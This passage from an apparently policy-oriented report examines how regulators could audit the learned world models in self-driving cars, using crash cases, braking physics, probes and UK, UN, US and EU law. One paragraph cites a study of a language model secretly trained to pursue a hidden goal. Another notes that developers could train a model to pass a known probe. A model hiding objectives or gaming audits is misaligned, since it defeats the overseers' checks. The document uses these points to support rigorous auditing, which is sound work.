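| The classification kept changing | Push a bicycle across a test track at night and log every change |
| A change of classification removed the history | Replay a recorded crossing, change only the label halfway through, and check that the predicted path stays the same |
| Pedestrians had no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | Move dummies across the track at many places and compare their predicted and actual paths |
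| The system delayed braking, then withheld it | Move a dummy into the car's way just over a second ahead and measure the impact speed |

The label-changing test is the pipeline's version of an activation intervention. Engineers could also have found the last three faults by reading the design. Finding similar faults in a single learned network requires probes, because neither the design documents nor a list of labels would reveal them.

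After the crash, Thatcham Research in the UK recreated the conditions with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo of the same model and year, with its factory emergency braking switched on, either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. That result is not evidence about Uber's software, but Uber could have run the same test before the crash.

Uber's test fleet had already driven the route about 50,000 times, but the extra miles had not solved the problem. Its operators reported occasionally encountering people crossing between junctions. If operators took over each time, those trips would have ended safely without the software having to predict the crossing.

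Uber afterwards changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and removed action suppression. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said it had run the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version, and that this version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The fix may well have worked, but Uber tested it itself, on a single crash that it had spent six months studying. A better test would have used crossings that the developers had never seen, such as someone pushing a pram or a wheelchair.

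### San Francisco, 2023: a person under the car

In October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) gives a timeline assembled from the investigation reports. A Nissan with a human driver hit her first, in the next lane, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. The robotaxi had been tracking her for more than 35 seconds by then. Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them, but its software didn't account for that possibility.

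After the first collision, the robotaxi tracked the pedestrian only intermittently. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before the second collision. Braking at that moment would have prevented any contact, but the car sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 8.3 metres per second.

The next error was more like a faulty world model. The car wrongly registered a side impact and did not recognise that a person was underneath it. Pulling over can be sensible after a side impact, so the car began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped, and dragged her 6 metres. It stopped before it had finished pulling over because a slipping wheel triggered a fault response. One of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

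Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the engineering firm Exponent found the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. According to Koopman, whose timeline draws on Exponent's report, this can be true only of the period before the first collision. A tracking test in ordinary traffic would therefore have missed the problem. An auditor would need to use a dummy that falls, slides across the bonnet and disappears below the sensors, then check whether the car's internal state still includes a person close to it. If it doesn't, the car should at least wait for a human to check the camera images before moving.

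An auditor should get the complete logs directly from the vehicle, because a company may not disclose everything that happened. According to an investigation by Cruise's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before the company met with officials the next day. Cruise did not mention the dragging to its regulators. It intended the video to "speak for itself," but a poor internet connection probably kept some of them from seeing all of it.

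### 2026: an officer hidden by traffic

Keeping track of something that has gone out of view is still difficult. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis over how they responded to people directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then temporarily hidden from view.

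AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car-news article, summarises Waymo's filing more fully. On 8 May 2026, an officer signalled the robotaxi to stop at a junction, and it stopped. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of a report from Waymo to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, probably describes the same crash. It lists the location as Austin, the speed as 8 mph and the damage as property only, but the exact date is redacted.

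AutoSpies concludes that the car's software apparently lost the officer's order, but the software may instead have kept the order and let the clear junction override it. A probe could distinguish the two. The auditor would train the probe to detect from the software's internal state whether an officer has told the car to stop, then take readings while a van hides the officer. If the reading drops when the officer disappears, the order was probably lost from the internal state. If the reading stays high and the car still moves, the fault is more likely to be in the planning. Restoring or strengthening the encoded order should then show whether the planner responds to it at all.

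Waymo's filings from the same year contain both kinds of fault. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane. A probe for standing water could score perfectly on such a car. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that drove at speed into motorway construction zones, either because they prioritised avoiding other hazards or because they failed to recognise the zone. The filing joins these causes with "and/or", although the first would require better planning and the second better recognition.

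Auditors also have to repeat their tests after a fix. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing. The company updated the software, but The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Such a fault can affect the whole fleet, because every car runs the same software. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the November recalls affected a fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

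### When one simulator both trains and tests the driver

Nobody can stage thousands of rare and dangerous events with real people. As Zhang and colleagues say, simulation is often the only practical way to test them at scale, and the most useful simulator often belongs to the company selling the vehicle.

Some simulators are now learned world models. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* gives Nvidia's Cosmos as an example of a model that can generate simulations or training data for robots and vehicles. Parmar lists GAIA-1, which generates video that responds to a driver's actions, among the models used to simulate rare traffic situations and train driving systems. These uses don't show that a simulated car behaves correctly on a wet road. To show that, a developer would have to publish simulated stopping distances next to measured ones for each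 surface in the operating domain.

When the same simulator is used for training and testing and it understates skidding, as in the rain example from Zhang and colleagues, training is likely to make the problem worse. A car rewarded for finishing trips quickly will learn to drive faster wherever it can do so without crashing in the simulator, including where it avoids a crash only because the simulator understates skidding.

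A second simulator helps only if its errors are independent of the first's. Stanford Law School describes a robot whose control model and safety layer both rely on one camera. When a pallet blocks the camera's view, the safety layer confirms the control model's mistake. Two driving simulators trained on the same dry-road recordings could likewise confirm each other's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues want independent parties to choose the test conditions as well as run the tests, since a vendor could otherwise select conditions in which its car does well.

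### A braking error in numbers

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle on a wet, level road. Its shortest stopping distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $g$ is 9.81 m/s² and $\mu$ is the friction between tyres and road. This example assumes a wet-road friction of 0.4, which gives a stopping distance of 28.7 metres.

Now suppose the car's world model never represents friction below 0.6, because the simulator that trained it never went lower. The model forecasts a stopping distance of 19.1 metres, and a planner that leaves no margin starts braking at that distance. With $\hat\mu$ for the friction in the model, the car reaches the obstacle at

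$$v_{\text{hit}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2\mu g\hat d} = v\sqrt{1 - \frac{\mu}{\hat\mu}}$$

where $\hat d$ is the forecast stopping distance. Here $v_{\text{hit}}$ is 8.7 metres per second, or 31 km/h. The next table shows how the result depends on the model's error when the true friction is 0.4.

| Friction in the model | Braking starts at | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 28.7 m | 0 m/s |
| 0.44 | 26.1 m | 4.5 m/s |
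| 0.50 | 22.9 m | 6.7 m/s |
| 0.60 | 19.1 m | 8.7 m/s |

Overestimating friction by only 10% leaves the car moving at 30% of its initial speed at the point where it should have stopped, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. A safety margin of 3 metres would cover that error, but the model with the limit of 0.6 brakes 9.6 metres too late.

A model that cannot represent friction below 0.6 would cause no trouble on a dry road. In Tempe, the police calculated that the SUV could have braked at an average of 0.92 g, which corresponds to a friction of about 0.92 and a stopping distance of 12.5 metres from 15 metres per second. The model can represent that friction correctly, so any number of dry-road tests would not reveal the error.

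As with the storms, an average over all driving could hide it too. Parmar defines a model's representational risk as

$$\mathcal{R} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[D_{TV}\big(P^*(\cdot \mid s,a),\ P_\theta(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\right]$$

For each situation $s$ and action $a$ that occur in use, $D_{TV}$ compares the true probabilities of what happens next, $P^*$, with the model's, $P_\theta$. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. If the model is wrong about 1% of situations and perfect in the rest, the risk is at most 0.01. $D_{TV}$ also ignores how far a predicted outcome is from the true one. When the true stopping distance is exactly 28.7 metres, definite forecasts of 28.6 and 19.1 metres both count as completely wrong. A regulator would learn more from the error in metres, reported separately for each surface.

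### Finding the error

In the simulator that trained the car, wet roads have a friction coefficient of 0.6. The car starts braking 19.1 metres from the obstacle and stops just in time in every trial, so running more trials would not reveal the error. The model would also score very well on latent rollout consistency with recordings from this simulator, since its forecasts match them. Setting the simulator to heavier rain might change only the images and leave the friction at 0.6. A car with a correct model would look worse in this test because it would start braking 9.6 metres earlier than the simulator requires, and a developer might then train it to brake later.

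No published study appears to have probed a driving model for friction, so this test is a proposal. The auditor drives the car over surfaces with independently measured friction, from about 0.3 to 0.9, and fits a probe to the latent states recorded on some of the drives. For the remaining drives, the auditor plots the probe's readings against the measurements. If the model has the limit, the readings should stop falling at around 0.6, even on surfaces with lower measured friction.

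The plot matters because a high R-squared can hide the limit. Suppose there are ten test drives, one on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.4 and three each at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A probe that reads 0.6 on the slippery surface and is exactly right on the others still has an R-squared of 0.80.

A wrong friction reading on a slippery road doesn't always mean the model is faulty. Two surfaces may be impossible to tell apart until the car acts on them, so the auditor should compare readings from before and after gentle braking. The reading should move towards the measured value once the car has braked. Until then, a safe planner would allow for the lower friction of the two surfaces.

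An activation intervention then tests whether the model's forecasts use the encoded friction. The auditor takes a recorded approach on a dry road, commands full braking, and changes the encoded friction from 0.9 to 0.6. The forecast stopping distance should increase from 12.7 to 19.1 metres. Changing the encoded friction to 0.4 should then increase it to 28.7 metres. If the first edit works but the second leaves the forecast near 19.1 metres, the limit is probably in the dynamics model. If neither edit works, the model may not use the encoded friction, or the edit may have missed some of the dimensions that carry it, as single-probe edits did in V-JEPA 2.

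A track test can then confirm the error. On a wet surface with a measured friction of 0.4, the auditor orders full braking at a set point and compares the forecast stopping distance with the actual one. The auditor has to choose the braking point at first, because the car's own planner might never brake that hard. Later runs let the planner decide, with a soft target as the obstacle. Starting at 7.5 metres per second is safer and still informative, since the correct stopping distance is 7.2 metres and the faulty forecast is 4.8 metres.

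| Test at 15 m/s | Correct model | Model limited to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reading after gentle braking, true friction 0.4 | About 0.4 | About 0.6 |
| Forecast after editing friction to 0.4 | 28.7 m | About 19.1 m |
| Forecast and measured distance on the track | 28.7 m and 28.7 m | 19.1 m and 28.7 m |
| Forecast and simulated distance in the faulty simulator | 28.7 m and 19.1 m | 19.1 m and 19.1 m |

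The track test is the only one of these that compares the forecast with a real stop, so it should decide whether the car passes. The probe and the intervention help the auditor locate the fault and decide where else to look. If the readings stop falling at 0.6, for example, the car will probably do even worse on ice, which the auditor may not have tested. The developer would then have to correct the simulator using track measurements before retraining the car, and repeat every earlier test that relied on the simulator's wet roads.

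## Where an internal audit would fit in Britain's self-driving authorisation

An auditor would need a legal right to run the friction tests on the car's model, and a regulator would need a legal way to act on the results. Britain is a good place to look for both because it is still writing its rules. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law on 20 May 2024, but its authorisation scheme has not started. The official text, current to 12 June 2026, marks that part of the Act as "prospective", which broadly means that the government has set no date for it to take effect.

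### From type approval to monitoring

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper, describes three stages of control. Type approval checks whether a vehicle meets technical, safety and environmental standards. Authorisation then determines whether it can drive safely and legally without a driver. Once the vehicle is in use on the road, officials monitor its safety data, enforce the rules and investigate incidents.

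Authorisation depends on the "self-driving test", which a vehicle passes if one of its features is intended to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. In the Act, "autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The result can vary with place and circumstances, so a shuttle could pass for a business park in daylight but fail for a motorway at night.

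The transport secretary can authorise one vehicle or a whole type. Each authorisation must specify the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle passes the test, which in effect defines its operating domain. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, takes general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass. The Act also lets the government require a separate operator's licence for journeys with nobody on board who is responsible for the driving.

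The transport secretary can suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction, stops meeting a requirement or no longer passes the test everywhere it has permission to drive. If the secretary only suspects one of these, they can still suspend the authorisation temporarily during an enquiry.

### Ten principles about behaviour

The transport secretary can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. Its aims must be a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, and safer roads overall. The Department for Transport published a draft on 17 June 2026. Under its ten principles, a self-driving vehicle should:

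1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. keep control of its movement at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt its driving to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone
7. interact safely with all road users, especially those most at risk
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. operate only within the limits of its design
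10. take account of the territory where it will drive

The department considers a careful and competent driver better than the average one, since the average includes people who are distracted or drunk. It chose principles about behaviour so that officials can test them. The agencies responsible for driving tests and vehicle certification have already adapted the driving examiners' framework, initially to assess applications for commercial pilots.

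The department decided against a principle on explainability, concluding that explainability and cyber resilience are "best dealt with elsewhere". It points to a separate document for cyber security but doesn't say where explainability should be covered. A principle on explainability might not have led to an internal audit, because a company could satisfy it by giving reasons for individual decisions without showing that its model tracks grip.

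Internal evidence is more relevant to principles 3, 4 and 9. A car can't adapt to ice, or recognise that ice is beyond its limits, unless something inside it registers the ice. The draft specifies only the resulting behaviour.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin on Mondaq. techUK, a technology trade association, reports in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that the department will now analyse the responses, and that consultation on the rest of the framework should follow around the turn of the year. techUK supports principles based on behaviour. It also wants the department to publish a map of where the framework deals with each major public concern, including those left out of the statement. This map would show whether the framework covers explainability at all.

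### Where internal evidence could enter

Neither the Act's authorisation provisions nor the draft principles mention a model's internal numbers. Parliament wrote the powers in this table for general purposes, and it is an inference that they could be used for an internal audit.

| Stage | What internal evidence could inform | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Whether good test results are likely to carry over to untested conditions | Regulations on the content of applications, the examination of vehicles and the requirements a vehicle must meet |
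| Terms of the authorisation | Which roads, speeds and weather to allow | The duty to specify locations and circumstances, and the power to attach conditions |
| Use on the road | Whether an update has changed how the model represents a hazard | Notices that demand information or interviews, and search warrants |
| Suspected fault | Whether to restrict the vehicle while someone tests it | Temporary suspension or variation |

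The powers to demand information are weakest when a company first applies, because information notices can go only to a "regulated body" and the Act treats an applicant as one "seeking to become" such a body. For a first application, the government would have to rely on regulations. Its power to make them looks broad enough to require internal evidence without another Act of Parliament, though no court has tested that reading.

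An information notice can require a company to hand over documents, or existing information in a new form. It is less clear whether it could require the company to run an experiment, such as editing the friction encoded in its model and recording the new forecast. A condition of authorisation could avoid this doubt by requiring the company to keep a frozen copy of every released model and run specified tests on it. A search warrant would be a poor substitute. It lets officials operate a company's computers, but it lasts only a month and normally covers one visit, while a technical audit would need the developer's engineers and probably many sessions.

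The penalties for giving false information would give an audit some force. Anyone, including an applicant, who gives the transport secretary false or misleading information relevant to safety can go to prison for up to five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. A developer who gave auditors a different model from the one in its cars would therefore run a serious legal risk.

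Withholding information is an offence only if a regulatory requirement or a notice calls for that information. If a developer's engineers discovered that its model never represents friction below 0.6, the company might lawfully keep quiet, provided that no rule required it to report internal tests and that what it did submit wasn't misleading. A duty to disclose such tests would be an easy first step because the regulator wouldn't have to run any probes.

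### The case for judging behaviour alone

Behavioural tests measure what a car does, and that is what causes injuries. A badly encoded speed does no harm if the car always stops in time. A regulator who refused TD-MPC2 because of its poor rollouts on CartPole would have rejected a working controller.

Behavioural tests also work for any system design. Uber's 2018 system had labelled categories and no single latent state, while a vision-language-action model outputs movements without forecasting their effects, but the same wet-road braking test works for both. A rule that prescribed a particular probe could be out of date within a few years.

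An internal finding is also easier to dispute. If a regulator refused authorisation because a friction probe scored badly, the company could reply that the auditor had used the wrong labels, read the wrong layer or edited too few dimensions. Researchers have had each of these problems in published experiments. The company would have much less room to dispute a test in which its car hit a soft target on a wet track. Developers could also train a model to satisfy a known probe, and a good probe score doesn't guarantee correct predictions. Drag could be read almost perfectly from the robot-finger model, but the model still predicted the effect of drag backwards.

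People also get their driving licences through behavioural tests, but those tests are only a limited guide to testing neural networks, because an examiner who watches a learner for less than an hour relies on a lot of background knowledge about people. A learner who slows down in rain has probably slipped on ice before and expects ice to be worse. Nobody can assume the same of a neural network. The taxi networks, for example, navigated almost perfectly until they had to take a detour.

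The regulator can check for a suspected weakness by adding conditions such as ice to its behavioural tests, but the combinations soon become too numerous to test. Ten factors, such as surface, light, speed and load, with five values each, can combine in 9,765,625 ways.

### What a record without failures can prove

Suppose that each of $n$ independent trials has the same probability $p$ of failure. The probability that all of them succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

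$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a car makes 20 emergency stops on ice without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 15%. Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes 300 stops without a failure.

The same calculation works for fatal crashes if each mile counts as a trial. Britain has roughly 5 road deaths per billion vehicle miles and the United States roughly 12, which can serve as approximate benchmarks for fatal crashes. In arguing for the draft principles, the Department for Transport cites research by Waymo covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025. The table shows what a fleet could prove by driving that distance, or some longer ones, without a fatal crash.

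| Miles without a fatal crash | 95% upper bound, fatal crashes per billion miles |
|---|---|
| 56.7 million | 53 |
| 250 million | 12 |
| 600 million | 5 |
| 1.2 billion | 2.5 |

On this evidence alone, a fleet that had driven 56.7 million miles without a fatal crash could still be ten times as deadly as British traffic. Waymo's total has grown since then. Assuming the 4,488 vehicles in its November recalls each drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would need about 2.7 years without a fatal crash to reach 600 million miles.

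Even a fleet twice as safe as the British benchmark would usually fail to produce such a record. It would average 1.5 fatal crashes in 600 million miles, so its chance of having none is only 22%. One fatal crash would raise the upper bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, and the fleet would then need about 950 million miles in total.

The formula also assumes a constant risk, but a company will update its software many times over hundreds of millions of miles. The same software runs in every car, so one fault could cause several crashes in the same week. The total mileage is also weak evidence about rare conditions. If 1% of the 600 million miles were on slippery surfaces, the upper bound for those miles would be 500 fatal crashes per billion, a hundred times the benchmark.

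This helps explain why the department rejected a numerical safety target. It expects early British deployments to be too small to support statistically significant conclusions, and notes that crash figures become available only after authorisation.

Behavioural evidence is much stronger for more common harms, which take fewer miles to measure. Waymo's peer-reviewed research found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than for human drivers over the same 56.7 million miles, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. A separate study of insurance claims, covering 25.3 million miles and using data that Waymo provided, found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury. Both concern one company on American roads, as the department acknowledges, but they are still better evidence of everyday safety than any probe could provide.

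Internal evidence can't lower the bound by a known amount, because nobody has measured how often a good internal result predicts safe driving. But it can help a regulator decide which miles to count together. If a model's forecasts change correctly with friction, wet-road results give some reason for confidence on slightly slipperier roads. Even a billion dry miles give no reason for confidence on those roads if the model's friction readings stop falling at 0.6.

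### The case for internal access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for giving auditors more than black-box access, which only lets them give a system inputs and observe its outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients. The gradients show how small changes to the input or the weights would alter the output. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, methods, documentation and the developer's own test results.

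Gradients could help an auditor search for the conditions that most distort a car's stopping forecast, instead of relying on track tests to reveal them. Activations could help explain a failure, such as whether the Waymo car that moved off against an officer's signal no longer represented the signal, or represented it but overrode it. These faults would need different repairs and put the car at risk in different situations. Outside-the-box access would show what the model had to predict in training, which affects how much sensor information it retains.

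Experiments on language models offer some support. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), four teams investigated a model that its developers had secretly trained to pursue a particular goal. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model questions and didn't find it. Four teams is a very small sample, and because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, the result can't show how much the weights alone contributed. Nobody appears to have run a similar comparison on a driving model with planted faults, which would be more relevant to a licence.

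Access also increases the risk of theft, because a model's weights are valuable and every additional copy is another chance for someone to steal them. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal protections, such as letting auditors work through a controlled interface or on the developer's premises. In Britain, officials could supply the recorded drives, watch the developer's engineers run the tests and take away only the results. They would still need a way to confirm that the tested model was the one in the cars.

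Some findings don't require access to the model's weights. Richens and colleagues proved that an auditor can recover an agent's beliefs about its environment from its choices between goals, although those choices would be hard to set up for a car. A regulator should therefore ask for internal access where it would help answer a question that simpler tests can't.

### Safeguards outside the model

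A third approach is to limit the damage a wrong model can do, using measures that do not require anyone to interpret a latent state. An independent sensor could trigger the brakes, or a condition of authorisation could cap the car's speed.

The braking example shows how much a speed cap could reduce the severity of a collision. If a car's model uses a friction coefficient of 0.6 on a road where the true value is 0.4, the car reaches the obstacle at 58% of its initial speed, whatever that speed was. From 15 metres per second, it hits at 8.7 metres per second. With a cap of 7.5, it hits at 4.3, with a quarter of the energy. A cap also makes a fixed safety margin more useful. The car brakes 9.6 metres too late at 15 metres per second but only 2.4 metres too late at 7.5, so a 3-metre margin would prevent the collision only at the lower speed.

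Simple rules might have helped in past crashes. A rule that kept the Cruise robotaxi still after a collision until a person had checked its cameras would have prevented it from dragging the pedestrian. In the Tempe crash, the Volvo's factory emergency braking might have helped if Uber had not switched it off to avoid radar interference.

That decision also shows that external safeguards can interfere with the main system, and that false alarms tempt developers to weaken them. A backup that relies on the same camera can repeat the main system's mistake. Stopping isn't always safe, especially in a fast motorway lane or in front of an ambulance.

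With external safeguards, a regulator could use internal evidence without relying on a probe for the final decision. If a probe suggested that a car's model couldn't represent low friction, the transport secretary could limit the car's speed on wet roads, or bar it from them, until track tests settled the question. If the car passed, the transport secretary could lift the restriction. If the auditor was wrong, the company would lose some trips for a while, but ignoring a correct warning could do far more harm.

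### The UN, American and European approaches

In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved rules for automated driving systems. The formal notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the regulation on type approval, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported that the rules would take effect in about a month. The regulation will become law only if no more than a fifth of the countries object, and only for those that accept it. Britain plans to use it in its own type approval.

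The UN rules require a manufacturer to have an audited safety management system, show that its vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor the vehicle in use. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations, describes a regulation that relies more on these duties and on a "safety case" than on strict pass/fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument in which the manufacturer supports each claim with evidence. A developer could voluntarily include evidence from an internal audit. Siddartha Khastgir, quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the approach "technology neutral", so the rules are unlikely to require a particular internal test.

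Its treatment of simulation comes closer to an audit of a world model. Virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a June proposal that manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. Under this proposal, a manufacturer using the faulty braking simulator would document that it never represents friction below 0.6. Comparing simulated stopping distances with measured ones could reveal this without access to the simulator's internal numbers. A probe would be useful if the simulator were a learned model and nobody had measured the relevant surfaces.

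The negotiators are also drafting guidance on what counts as evidence. The forum could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). If the guidance accepted internal tests as support for a safety case, approval authorities could consider them consistently without changing the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a separate group on AI plans to submit a reference document in June 2027.

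The United States has no federal approval stage of this kind. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA intervenes through investigations and recalls. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless operation. At the federal level, internal evidence would therefore be most useful after something went wrong, for example to check whether a software update fixed the fault described in a recall.

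The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires an outside body to assess certain products whose safety functions rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", a phrase that may not cover a model whose weights no longer change after sale. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets a body assessing certain high-risk systems examine the trained model, including its parameters, if the body gives reasons and has exhausted other reasonable ways to check compliance. This power wouldn't ordinarily apply to the approval of a car, but it shows that legislators can write a right of access to a model into product law.

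### The Stanford proposals

In their July 2026 brief, Zhang and colleagues argue that rigid rules would be premature, and that safeguards should become stricter as a system gets closer to safety-critical use. They want public funding for benchmarks, incident reporting and shared data on how machines' actions affect the physical world. They also propose that a government agency that relies on a vendor's simulator should be able to examine it, and that the agency should combine simulation with real-world tests.

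They also propose a time-stamped record of what a system perceived, what state it inferred and what it did. For a learned world model, the inferred state would be a list of unlabelled numbers. The record would be hard to interpret without validated probes, so this requirement already depends on some of the methods used in an internal audit.

The brief's most important finding for a regulator is that "the science for rigorous audits does not yet exist". Zhang and colleagues offer little direct argument for this beyond criticising existing benchmarks, but the experiments on control models support it. Small position errors determined whether LeWorldModel solved CartPole, and no comparable threshold exists for any quantity in a car. The brief therefore recommends that existing safety regimes keep requiring rigorous field tests until better methods are ready. A regulator who accepted that advice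 could still start collecting internal evidence, but couldn't yet justify a pass mark based on it.

Stanford's AI institute, which published the brief, discloses financial support from companies it discusses, including Nvidia and Google. Fei-Fei Li is also chief executive of World Labs, which builds world models. The institute says no outside body determines its findings. These interests matter most for the recommendations against rigid rules and for public investment, since both could benefit the industry. They give less reason to doubt the finding about audits, because that finding makes it harder for a company to present its world model as proven safe.

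The brief prompted an update to an existing framework at Stanford Law School. *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* ties validation to the intended use. It applies when a model's inferences move equipment, inform a safety decision or support a certification that others rely on. Whoever deploys the system must then establish that its learned environment is valid for that use, and must test a simulation-trained system in the real world before deployment. The framework is a reference for designers, buyers and auditors. It has no legal force and doesn't specify how accurate a model must be.

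Its questions could still go almost directly into a British application form. They cover what the learned environment must represent, where it stops being reliable, whether anyone has independently tested how well results transfer to real conditions, and who can stop deployment when the evidence proves inadequate. In Britain, the transport secretary could suspend an authorisation on suspicion alone once the scheme is in force.

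## An audit assembled from the cases, and what it would miss

A regulator with the legal power to demand internal evidence would still have to decide which tests to ask for and how much weight to give each result. The experiments and crash investigations described so far supply the tests, but researchers designed them for different purposes, and none covers the whole path from a camera image to a safe stop.

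### How the cases compare

| Case | Subject of the test | Access needed | True values known? | Effect on a real decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi routes | Whether the same corner allows the same onward routes | Outputs, plus activations for the probe | Yes, from the street map | No, simulated rides only |
| Orbits | Whether the network contains the force of gravity | Weights and activations | Yes, from the simulator | No |
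| V-JEPA 2 | Whether direction and plausibility are readable and editable | Activations | Yes, in artificial videos | No |
| Three control models | Whether latent states and rollouts match the machine | Activations and recorded actions | Yes, from the simulator | Only in simulation |
| Rolling balls | Errors outside the training range | Outputs and control of the training data | Yes, from the simulator | No |
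| Storm images | Whether central pressure is readable in violent storms | Activations | Yes, from storm records | No |
| Robot arm | Whether injected activations control the movement | Power to change activations | Yes, object positions | Yes, a real arm moved |
| Tempe crash | What the software computed before the impact | Labelled logs | Reconstructed afterwards | Yes, a woman died |

No case has all three things a licence would involve: an unlabelled latent state, independently measured physical values, and a forecast on which a real machine acts. Researchers knew the true values best where no real machine depended on the model. In Tempe the consequences were real, but the software had labelled outputs, and investigators had to work out the true positions afterwards for a single event. The robot arm comes closest to combining known true values with a real machine, but its network outputs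 movements, so there was no forecast to check.

The tests with detours and unfamiliar ball speeds exposed failures through outputs alone. Researchers needed the activations to learn why a model failed. For example, a decoder showed that a taxi network that performed badly still placed routes at the correct corner. An auditor with limited time should therefore use internal tests mainly to explain failures and to choose the next physical test.

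### A sequence of tests for a warehouse cart

The sequence below is a synthesis of these cases, not an existing standard, and nobody appears to have run all of it on one system. The warehouse cart is a sensible first subject because an auditor can weigh its load, measure its stopping distance and drive it into foam without hurting anyone.

The auditor starts with the use and its hazards. Suppose the licence would let the cart carry up to 500 kg at up to 2 metres per second in aisles where people walk. The main hazard is that someone steps out and the cart doesn't stop in time.

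Next, the auditor lists the quantities behind that hazard and how they influence one another. If the brakes deliver a constant force $F$, a cart of total mass $m$ and speed $v$ stops in

$$d = \frac{mv^2}{2F}$$

With a braking force of 600 newtons, an empty cart of 100 kg stops from 2 metres per second in 0.33 metres, and a fully loaded cart of 600 kg stops in 2.0 metres. So the list contains a relation as well as a quantity, since six times the mass should mean six times the stopping distance. At this stage the auditors should also write down how large an error would be dangerous, before any results can influence the choice.

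To check whether the latent state represents mass, the auditor drives the cart with weighed loads in identical closed boxes. The auditor fits a probe to some of the drives and tests whether it can predict the mass on the others, with an untrained network and shuffled load records as controls. The camera can't show how heavy a closed box is, so the predictions should become accurate only after the cart has accelerated or braked. If they are accurate before the cart moves, the probe is probably picking up some other clue, such as which loading bay the cart is in.

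An activation intervention then shows whether the model uses the mass. When the auditor changes the encoded mass of an empty cart from 100 to 600 kg, the forecast stopping distance should grow from 0.33 to 2.0 metres. A random edit of the same size should change the distance much less.

To test the model's dynamics, the auditor runs rollouts under recorded motor commands and compares the decoded positions and speeds with measured ones, separately for light and heavy loads. The comparison should also include two baselines, one that predicts no movement and one that copies the most similar recording.

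Recordings of ordinary work can mislead here, as in the example of gentle and firm grips. Suppose workers drove the cart at 0.5 metres per second when it was full and at 2 metres per second when it was empty. The full cart stopped in about 0.13 metres and the empty one in 0.33, so a model could learn that heavy carts stop sooner. The auditor therefore assigns speeds to loads at random, which also produces the heavy, fast runs that the recordings lack. The auditor also tests extreme conditions at this stage, such as a wet floor or worn brakes. For each one, the auditor writes down the expected failure in advance, along with an equally unusual condition in which the model should succeed.

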